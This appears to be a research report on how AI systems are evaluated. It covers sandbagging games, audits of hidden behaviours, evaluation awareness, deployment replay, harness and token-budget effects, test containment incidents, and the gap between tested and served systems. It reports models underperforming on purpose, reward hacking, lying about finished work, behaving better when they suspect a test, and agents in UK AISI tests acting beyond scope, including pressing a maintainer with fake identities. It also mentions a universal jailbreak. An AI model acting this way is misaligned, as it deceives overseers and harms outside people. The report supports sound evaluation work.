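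The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, which it fine-tuned on a single correct worked example of a task. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly accused Cedar. The team also cleared one of the harmless models but withdrew its correct accusation against Oak, so it finished with two of five right. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and training on examples from other tasks didn't change Oak's hacking score. Taylor and colleagues later found that one hacking example would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points.

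Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning would have exaggerated how much ability Oak was hiding. Fine-tuning also added ten points to one harmless model's score on a set of difficult science questions, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers focus more on removing underperformance through training and less on detecting it. This seems right for measuring the limit of a model's abilities, because the evaluator needs only the score after training, not the reason the earlier score was lower. Judging the model's honesty does require knowing that reason, which fine-tuning doesn't establish.

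The study is small, with one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. In that game, the red team made little effort to hide anything. Using transcripts alone, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models and accused no harmless ones. The later underperforming models may have been unusually hard to catch, because the red team trained them directly to underperform and they never had to reason about it in writing. They may also have been unusually easy to fix, since a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist retraining.

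### Comparing tools on many models

Games with human players are slow, and a player who has learned the answer can't play the same game again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Most versions rarely disclosed their behaviour when asked.

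The agent could always chat with the model, and in most setups it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table covers all 56 models.

| Extra tool | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Unusual prompt formats, with the agent writing the prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
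| Starting the model's reply for it, with a second AI model writing many prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second AI model's help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model's help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The biggest improvement came without any added access, when a second model supplied a varied set of prompts. This raised the success rate by more than 16 points with every format. The unusual formats did not help an agent that had to write its own prompts, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it.

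On the group of models that was easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But on models trained more strictly against confessing, the agent did three to four points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty did worst because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

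Some of this was due to the agent. One internal tool showed that the model with the faked programming solutions was representing features of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of such evidence. In another case, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with an internal tool that describes activations in words. However, it also identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool.

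Black-box access here includes more than most products offer. The successful tools need an interface that lets the evaluator write the start of the model's reply or drop the chat format altogether, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. A developer could offer this without exposing any weights or activations, so it is one of the easier ways to improve access for outside evaluators. *AuditBench* didn't include fine-tuning as a tool, so its results don't count against Che and colleagues' findings or Taylor and colleagues'.

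### How far results from planted faults carry over

In all these experiments, researchers created the fault that evaluators then looked for, and the results depended heavily on how they created it. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, and on the hardest no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those that arise by accident in a frontier model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would inflate the success rates of white-box tools.

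In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe a bias in the opposite direction. They examined 80 published model organisms, which are models with a planted fault. Each was based on a two-billion-parameter Google model and trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions. The training also damaged the models in other ways. Their scores for general conversation fell to about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original's.

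Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, then tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's activations partway through its calculation as if they were its final word choice. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at recovering the hidden rule. In a second set of 19 models, success with the logit lens also rose with the models' general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

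So internal tools may sometimes have failed because the test models were damaged. Such damage could be part of the reason the logit lens helped little in *AuditBench*, although Wang and colleagues didn't test those models. Their evidence is a set of correlations in very small models, which is enough to make the ranking of tools in *AuditBench* provisional but doesn't show that white-box tools would outperform other tools on better test models.

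### What a transcript can change

Reading transcripts requires much less access than any of the internal methods, and it has already changed a published result. METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the raw results gave a horizon of about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding these successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

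Without the transcripts, the score would have overstated the model's abilities by a factor of about two. The lower figure also depends on judgement, because reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating, and a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Evaluators who run the tasks already have a record of the model's actions, so this kind of correction doesn't always need special access. Raw reasoning, which METR and Apollo Research have used in tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, can help show whether a model took a shortcut knowingly. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model's answers looked reassuring, but its reasoning often showed signs that it suspected it was being tested.

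Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3. When Apollo removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Unlike most of the results above, this one comes from a commercial model in which nobody had planted a fault. The experiment required control over the model's written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't get, but no access to activations or gradients.

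### Which claims need which access

Evaluators need the least access to show that something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that produced harmful cyber content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The attack worked through the model's inputs, using a custom harness that repeated the pattern throughout each conversation. Access to the model's gradients wouldn't have made the finding more convincing. To show that a product's safeguards are strong, evaluators also need a description of those safeguards. Outsiders can't query the safeguards a company uses internally unless the company gives them access. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

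Che and colleagues' results make it hard to accept, from prompts alone, that a model lacks a dangerous ability its developer has tried to suppress. The evaluator should be able to fine-tune the model on the task in question, since training on other tasks had no effect on Oak. The evaluator also needs a large enough computing budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model but has to stop at the smaller budget could still underestimate what it can do.

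No level of access is currently enough to show that a model has no hidden objective. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. The experiments so far make a better case for raw reasoning and fine-tuning than for activations. Probes and similar tools are still useful, because they gave the blue team its best warning about Cedar before the team could train the models. But a negative result from these tools is only weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

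## Stubbed tools, simulated environments and models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access to a model needs somewhere for it to act. Many current products are agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a mailbox. An evaluator who tested a payment agent with a real bank account could lose money, and the people the agent wrote to wouldn't know they were part of an experiment. Real services also change from day to day, so two models tested a week apart wouldn't face the same task.

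Evaluators therefore replace some or all of the outside world with stand-ins. A stub stands in for a single tool or service and returns prepared or simulated responses. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the tools, memory and filters that users would meet, and also to isolate the test so that it can't affect live systems. These aims conflict because, for example, a perfectly isolated mailbox can't receive messages from real people.

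### One invoice and four kinds of stand-in

Suppose an evaluator wants to test an office assistant that has email and payment tools, and tells it to pay this month's invoice from a printing firm. The mailbox contains the invoice and a later, fraudulent message that appears to come from the same firm and gives new bank details. A good assistant would check with the firm before paying.

The simplest stand-in gives fixed responses. The evaluator writes the emails in advance, and the payment tool answers every request with "payment accepted". Models are easy to compare because they all get the same material, and the log shows which account the assistant tried to pay. But an assistant that does the right thing and writes to the printing firm never gets an answer, so it looks as if it failed to finish. If it pays twice by mistake, the balance doesn't change and it sees no sign of the error. If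 it searches the mailbox in a way the evaluator didn't foresee, it gets an empty result, and the score reflects a gap in the stub.

A second language model can simulate the mailbox, the bank and the printing firm instead. It can respond to any search and write the firm's reply, so the test can continue beyond what the evaluator prepared. But it makes things up. It might write a reply confirming the fraudster's account number, which the real firm would never do, and the assistant would then have good reason to pay the wrong person. It might also fail to account for a payment made ten steps earlier.

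How convincing such a simulation is depends heavily on what information the simulating model has. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a trial with 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used agents based on GPT-5.4. OpenAI reran these sessions with GPT-5.5 while another model simulated the tools, then used a discriminator to try to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first the simulated sessions passed as real 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the discriminator did no better than chance, once the simulating model had the record of the original session, the code repository as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only connections to other sources. Outside evaluators rarely have material like this, so their simulations probably pass as real at a rate closer to 11.6%.

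Evaluators can also run a sandboxed copy of real software. The assistant uses an actual mail server and accounting package, filled with made-up accounts and isolated from outside systems. A payment lowers the balance, so a double payment shows up. But the sandbox contains no other people, so no bank employee queries the transfer, and the printing firm doesn't reply unless someone scripts its response.

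The copy may also contain traces of whoever built it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. According to UK AISI (2026), the agent identified the institute by name despite its initial countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An assistant that learned this much would have good reason to suspect that the invoice was fake.

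The fourth option is to replay real traffic. The evaluator takes a stored conversation in which a customer asked an earlier model about an invoice, deletes that model's last reply and has the new model write one. Everything before that reply is genuine, including typing errors. But the new model starts partway through, with whatever information the earlier model looked up. If it tries to open an email that the earlier model ignored, the record may not contain the text. The customer can't react to the new reply either, so the evaluator sees whether the assistant proposes to pay the fraudster but not whether the customer would have stopped the payment.

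### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation and describes it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, generates the next reply with the candidate model, searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimates how common each kind will be. After release, it runs the same measurements on the new model's real traffic. This last step distinguishes the method from a test that only looks realistic, because it can show that the estimates were wrong.

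OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made similar forecasts retrospectively for earlier GPT-5 series models. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. For behaviours that became much more or less common with a new model, replay beat both OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts and the assumption that nothing would change.

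Replay would also have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. That was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. The result is encouraging, but one case is little evidence of how often replay would miss something.

Forecasts can go wrong because the replay is unrealistic or because users start asking for different things once they have a better model. OpenAI separated these causes by replaying a released model's own traffic with that same model. Because the users and the model were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. The replay accounted for much of the error, especially the largest errors. OpenAI finds this encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

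However, OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replay also provides little evidence about attackers, who look for the prompts that ordinary customers don't send. OpenAI still recommends red-teaming for rare and severe failures.

A more basic problem for outside evaluators is that they don't have the conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. They generated new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's own production data. Estimates from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, with an average error factor of 2.44 against 1.75 in OpenAI's comparison, but this is surprisingly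 good for chats two or three years old. Replaying WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

The invoice assistant is the kind of system for which WildChat works worst. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the automated judge had a smaller effect. It raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although the judge became much worse at spotting concealed uncertainty.

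Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also appeared in the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios, the order was almost the same. They suggest that everyday conversations may help predict how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. If the second explanation is right, a regulator could learn little about rare, serious deception from a good ranking on either test.

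An outside group could use this method without OpenAI's data, but it would still need access to the unreleased model. It would also have to take the accuracy figures on trust, because only OpenAI can compare the forecasts with private traffic.

### The harness and the token budget

How well an agent remembers what it has read depends partly on its harness, so a poor harness can make a capable model look weak even in a test with a realistic mailbox.

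ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the benchmark's official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports 38.3% for the same model with two settings changed. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary when space runs out. With OpenAI's harness, the model used about a sixth as many output tokens as with the official one.

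GPT-6 Astra produced an even wider gap that September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on a set of unpublished games under two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

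The lower of these headline figures came from the "max" reasoning effort setting and the higher from "high". With both at "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness still accounts for nearly all of the gap. Changing the effort setting affected scores much more with the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

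ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, which makes the comparison fair. The Provider Adapter result is probably closer to what ChatGPT's users can get from the model, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A business that connects Astra to its own software and discards the reasoning after each step may get results closer to the lower score. Two systems with identical weights can therefore differ by more than 30 points, because the software around the weights also affects the score.

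OpenAI found the same effect in its simulated cyberattacks, where GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction. The company now asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is a sensible minimum, since customers already have Codex and an attacker is unlikely to choose a worse harness.

Token budgets also affect results. An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and evaluators usually stop it at a limit. UK AISI's gain of up to 59% from a tenfold larger budget came in cybersecurity, where an agent can easily check whether an attack has worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied whether larger budgets have the same effect in other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and allowed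 compaction and more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
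| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small budget isn't always too small. HealthBench has the smallest usual budget in the table, and giving models 600 times as much made almost no difference. The figure of 11.7 for FrontierMath is rough, because the gain varied a lot between models and the sample had only 12 problems.

Newer models usually gained more from a large budget than older ones did, so an evaluator who keeps the same small budget from year to year will tend to understate progress.

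### When a score is only a lower bound

Evaluators can check whether a token budget was large enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. For each run, McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the score at budget *t* is the share of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens, so the curve never falls. If it is still rising when the evaluator stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a bigger budget would probably have produced more successes.

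They measure the slope at the limit as

*g* = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks within 25 million tokens and 46% within 50 million. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, *g* is 6 / 0.301, or roughly 20 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything under one point as weak remaining growth. By that standard all ten models they examined on a set of UK AISI hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million, even though TerminalBench had gained little between its usual budget and that limit.

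A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached the limit of its ability either. The agent may have run out of turns, lost track of earlier work or lacked a tool. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can draw out.

Evaluators sometimes keep the token limit low on purpose. UK AISI caps tokens at 2.5 million when it estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, because without the cap they succeed so often that it can't calculate an estimate. The cap keeps models comparable but understates what all of them can do. That's reasonable for tracking a trend, but the same estimate would mislead a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

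OpenAI recommends reporting a score as a lower bound if it was still improving at the largest feasible budget. It also suggests giving the expected cost per success. If an attack works once in 50 tries and each try costs $20, a success costs about $1,000 on average, which is a more useful warning than a 2% success rate.

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if its successes are genuine. The score may be too high if the model exploited a flaw in the scoring or saw the answers in training. McFadyen and colleagues also count a run as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. That suits an attacker, who can keep trying until something works, but a patient with a medical question gets one answer and can't pick the best of several. On HealthBench in particular, scores fell when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last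 submission. The same experiment can therefore understate what an expert could get from a model and overstate what an ordinary user receives.

In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer often gets such feedback, because the break-in either works or fails, but someone asking for expert knowledge usually doesn't.

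### Noticing a test and acting on it

More tokens and a better harness won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Recognising a test doesn't by itself make the conduct premise false. Suppose the office assistant writes in its reasoning that the message with new bank details looks like a planted fraud test, and then checks with the printing firm. The test result holds for customers if the assistant would have checked anyway, but not if it checked only because it suspected a test. The transcript looks the same in both cases.

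Researchers often measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional evaluations such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a test when asked may never have considered the possibility during the task.

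Reading the model's reasoning gets closer to what happened during the task, but it misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic looked for these unwritten suspicions in its model Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs of unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned this awareness in 0.8%.

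Internal tests of this kind usually start from pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the method for six models that anyone can download. One prompt in each pair says that the model is talking to a real user, and the other says that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The difference between the resulting activations gives a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers can score other prompts by how far their activations lie along this direction, or use it as a steering vector to push the model towards treating a test as real use. A probe built this way may respond mainly to explicit statements about who is asking, and less to the model's own inference that it may be in a test.

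Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to infer a model's behaviour from whether it recognises a test. Apollo gave the model a reason to do badly by creating situations in which a high score could lead the developer to remove an ability or block the model's release. In 2025, GPT-5 had sometimes underperformed on purpose to keep its abilities, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5.5 didn't, and it scored 99.6% in the task where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

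OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and that some of them specifically mentioned a sandbagging test. In matching samples without the incentive, the figure was 0%. The incentive, which is the most important part of the test, therefore seems to have revealed that it was a test. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to underperform, or it may have avoided underperforming because it recognised the test.

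Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model would still have answered about 99% of those correctly. Stated suspicion therefore can't account for the whole result, though unstated suspicion still could.

Recognising tests more often also didn't make GPT-5.5 behave well in all of them. It voiced clear suspicion that it was being tested in 22.1% of all Apollo's samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. Yet when Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it lied about having finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

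To find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the task the same. Apollo Research did this in its work with OpenAI on o3. Covert misbehaviour nearly doubled when Apollo removed the model's speculation about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when Apollo inserted such speculation. This is good evidence that suspicion made o3 behave better. Apollo also reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. Steering a model's internals can have side effects, though, so part of that increase might have another cause.

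Other studies have found weaker or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) in which steering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two more results. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

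These findings can be consistent with the o3 result, because they concern different models and behaviours. But they count against the common shortcut of treating the rate of evaluation awareness as the rate of invalid results. The 52% rate for GPT-5.5 is a reason to doubt what the test shows about its conduct, but it doesn't mean that 52% of the answers would have been different in real use.

Hua and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to add type hints, an optional kind of label in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. When they steered its activations towards ordinary use, it added them less often, even in a test. Steering can therefore uncover how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. However, Hua and colleagues knew what they were looking for, whereas an evaluator testing a new commercial model doesn't know whether it has a second pattern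 of behaviour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That seems better than publishing a reassuring score with a caveat that most readers will skip.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment when METR (2026) evaluated it. METR might be more concerned if a future model showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because that model may have learned to evade monitoring. METR doesn't think a conventional test before release can settle whether a model has done so, since that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

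Replay is probably the best check so far on common behaviour. The model can hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones, and OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happens after release. Replay helps much less with the rare and serious misconduct that worries METR and Apollo, which may never come up in a sample of ordinary chats. It also relies partly on models continuing to reason legibly, because OpenAI uses their written reasoning to detect some kinds of misbehaviour.

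### When a test reaches real systems

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by connecting it to the real internet, but this can cause problems, as two evaluators found in July 2026.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents took actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The test used seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

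The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the 19 actions were not independent events.

The sandboxes were connected to the internet by design, so no agent broke out of one. UK AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope, but some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

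Irregular, the security firm, told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) says the incident involved a basic security weakness and no sophisticated escape. Irregular hasn't identified any effect beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still running when OpenAI published its account in August.

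People usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model might behave better when it suspects a test. Irregular's incident suggests that a model may also do things to a real target that it would otherwise avoid, if it believes everything around it is simulated. In that incident, the evaluator had encouraged the belief. UK AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and calls the evidence mixed.

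The incidents are also weaker evidence about the public products than the headlines might suggest. Both tests used reduced safeguards that ordinary customers don't get, and UK AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But the incidents do show that these models can behave this way without being asked. Tests with fixed responses couldn't have revealed this, because they contain no strangers to deceive.

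UK AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test rather than grant it by default, and will check that the intended route to a solution works. Irregular paused the evaluations, notified the affected parties, added safeguards to its test environment and began writing guidance on containing such tests. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a run. Tighter controls will make some tests less realistic, and UK AISI says it wants to keep as much realism as it can.

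## How the served system can differ from the tested one

The results of even a realistic and well-contained test can stop applying to the product if the developer changes the system afterwards, though only some changes invalidate them. A developer's statement that customers get "the same model" isn't enough to show that the results still apply, because people use the phrase in at least three senses.

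### Three senses of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two systems are the same if they have identical weights. Anyone with both weight files can check this by comparing them, but the comparison does not cover the rest of the system.

Two systems can also be the same in their output distribution, meaning that for any input, each possible answer is as likely from one system as from the other. Individual answers may still differ between runs. "Output" here means what the user receives after any filtering.

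In the loosest sense, two systems are the same if they have the same value of the tested property. For example, two systems that each comply with 2% of a fixed set of harmful requests are the same for that test, even if they write in very different styles. Someone who relies on a test result needs the tested and served systems to be the same only in this sense.

If two systems have identical output distributions, they will get the same result on any test that scores only outputs. If the distributions nearly match, there is a limit on how far the results can differ. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the tested system gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the same for the served system. The distance between them on that prompt is

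*d*(*x*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*|*x*) − *Q*(*y*|*x*)|

summed over all possible answers. If the test scores each answer between 0 and 1, the two average scores can differ by no more than the average of *d* over the test's prompts.

If that average is 0.005, an exam score of 80% could shift by at most half a percentage point, but a failure rate of 0.01% could rise to 0.51%, 51 times as high. A near-match is therefore good enough for estimating an average score but may be useless for estimating the rate of a rare failure. Long tasks make this worse, because a small difference at one step can change every later step. If an agent takes 100 steps and the distance at each is 0.005, the two systems could diverge in up to 39% of runs (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

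The limit doesn't apply to tests that go beyond outputs, such as fine-tuning the model. Two models can give the same answers but respond quite differently to fine-tuning if one has lost its knowledge of a subject and the other, like some of Che and colleagues' unlearned models, only seems to have.

The table applies the three senses to four common changes. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it uses less memory and runs faster. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At four bits it takes up about 35 gigabytes, but each stored number can take only 16 values.

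| Change | Same weights? | Same distribution of outputs? | Same value of the tested property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantised copy | No | Usually close | Usually for average scores, uncertain for rare failures |
| A new system prompt | Yes | No | Often for factual knowledge, often not for refusals or tone |
| A fine-tune that alters one behaviour | No | Close, except where that behaviour comes up | Not for that behaviour, and other behaviours need checking |
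| Classifiers switched on | Yes | No, on requests that the classifiers block | Yes for what the bare model can do, no for what users can get out of the product |

Identical weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for test results to hold for the deployed model. A quantised copy has different weights but may get the same exam score. Shevlane's mathematics chatbot had the same weights as the bare model but behaved differently.

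Average scores can also hide changes in a quantised copy. If the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the copy gets ten of those wrong but ten others right, the score is still 70 although a fifth of the results have changed. An evaluator who wants to know whether a compressed model still refuses dangerous requests should test refusals directly rather than infer them from an unchanged exam score.

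### The layers of a served system

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide changes after release into three layers. The model layer covers further training, distillation and quantisation. The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval (looking up documents and adding them to the prompt), tools, routing and how much computing the model may use per request. The surface layer covers differences between a developer's chatbot and its API. They argue that current governance rules mostly address the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

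Each layer puts different results at risk. The directions below are tendencies, and a particular change can go the other way.

| Part of the system | Typical difference | Results at risk | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model after the test | All kinds | Either way: later training often adds both abilities and refusals |
| Precision and serving software | Compression, or a fault on some servers | Capability scores, rare failures | The test usually overstates ability |
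| System prompt | New instructions | Refusals, tone, some capability scores | Either way |
| Classifiers | Off in the test, on in the product | Strength of safeguards | The test overstates what users can obtain |
| Retrieval and tools | The product has more of them | Capability ceilings, resistance to manipulation | The test understates the risk |
| Routing and fallback models | Another model answers some requests | All kinds | Towards the other model's results |
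| Reasoning budget | The product allows less reasoning, or more | Capability scores | The test overstates ability if users get less, and understates it if they get more |
| Surface | Evaluators use the API, customers use an app | Whatever the two set up differently | Either way |

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system, or a whole company, from one part studied alone. Most of the mistakes in the table are abstraction errors.

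### Testing one set of weights and releasing another

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, within a computing budget of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

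ARC Prize ran the puzzles again on the released model, which scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). At medium, the model returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below either figure for the preview.

At high effort, the released model returned only 37 of the 100 answers and got 82% of those right. Although that looks close to the preview's performance, ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because it noticed that the answers that came back first were more often correct, and that the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed.

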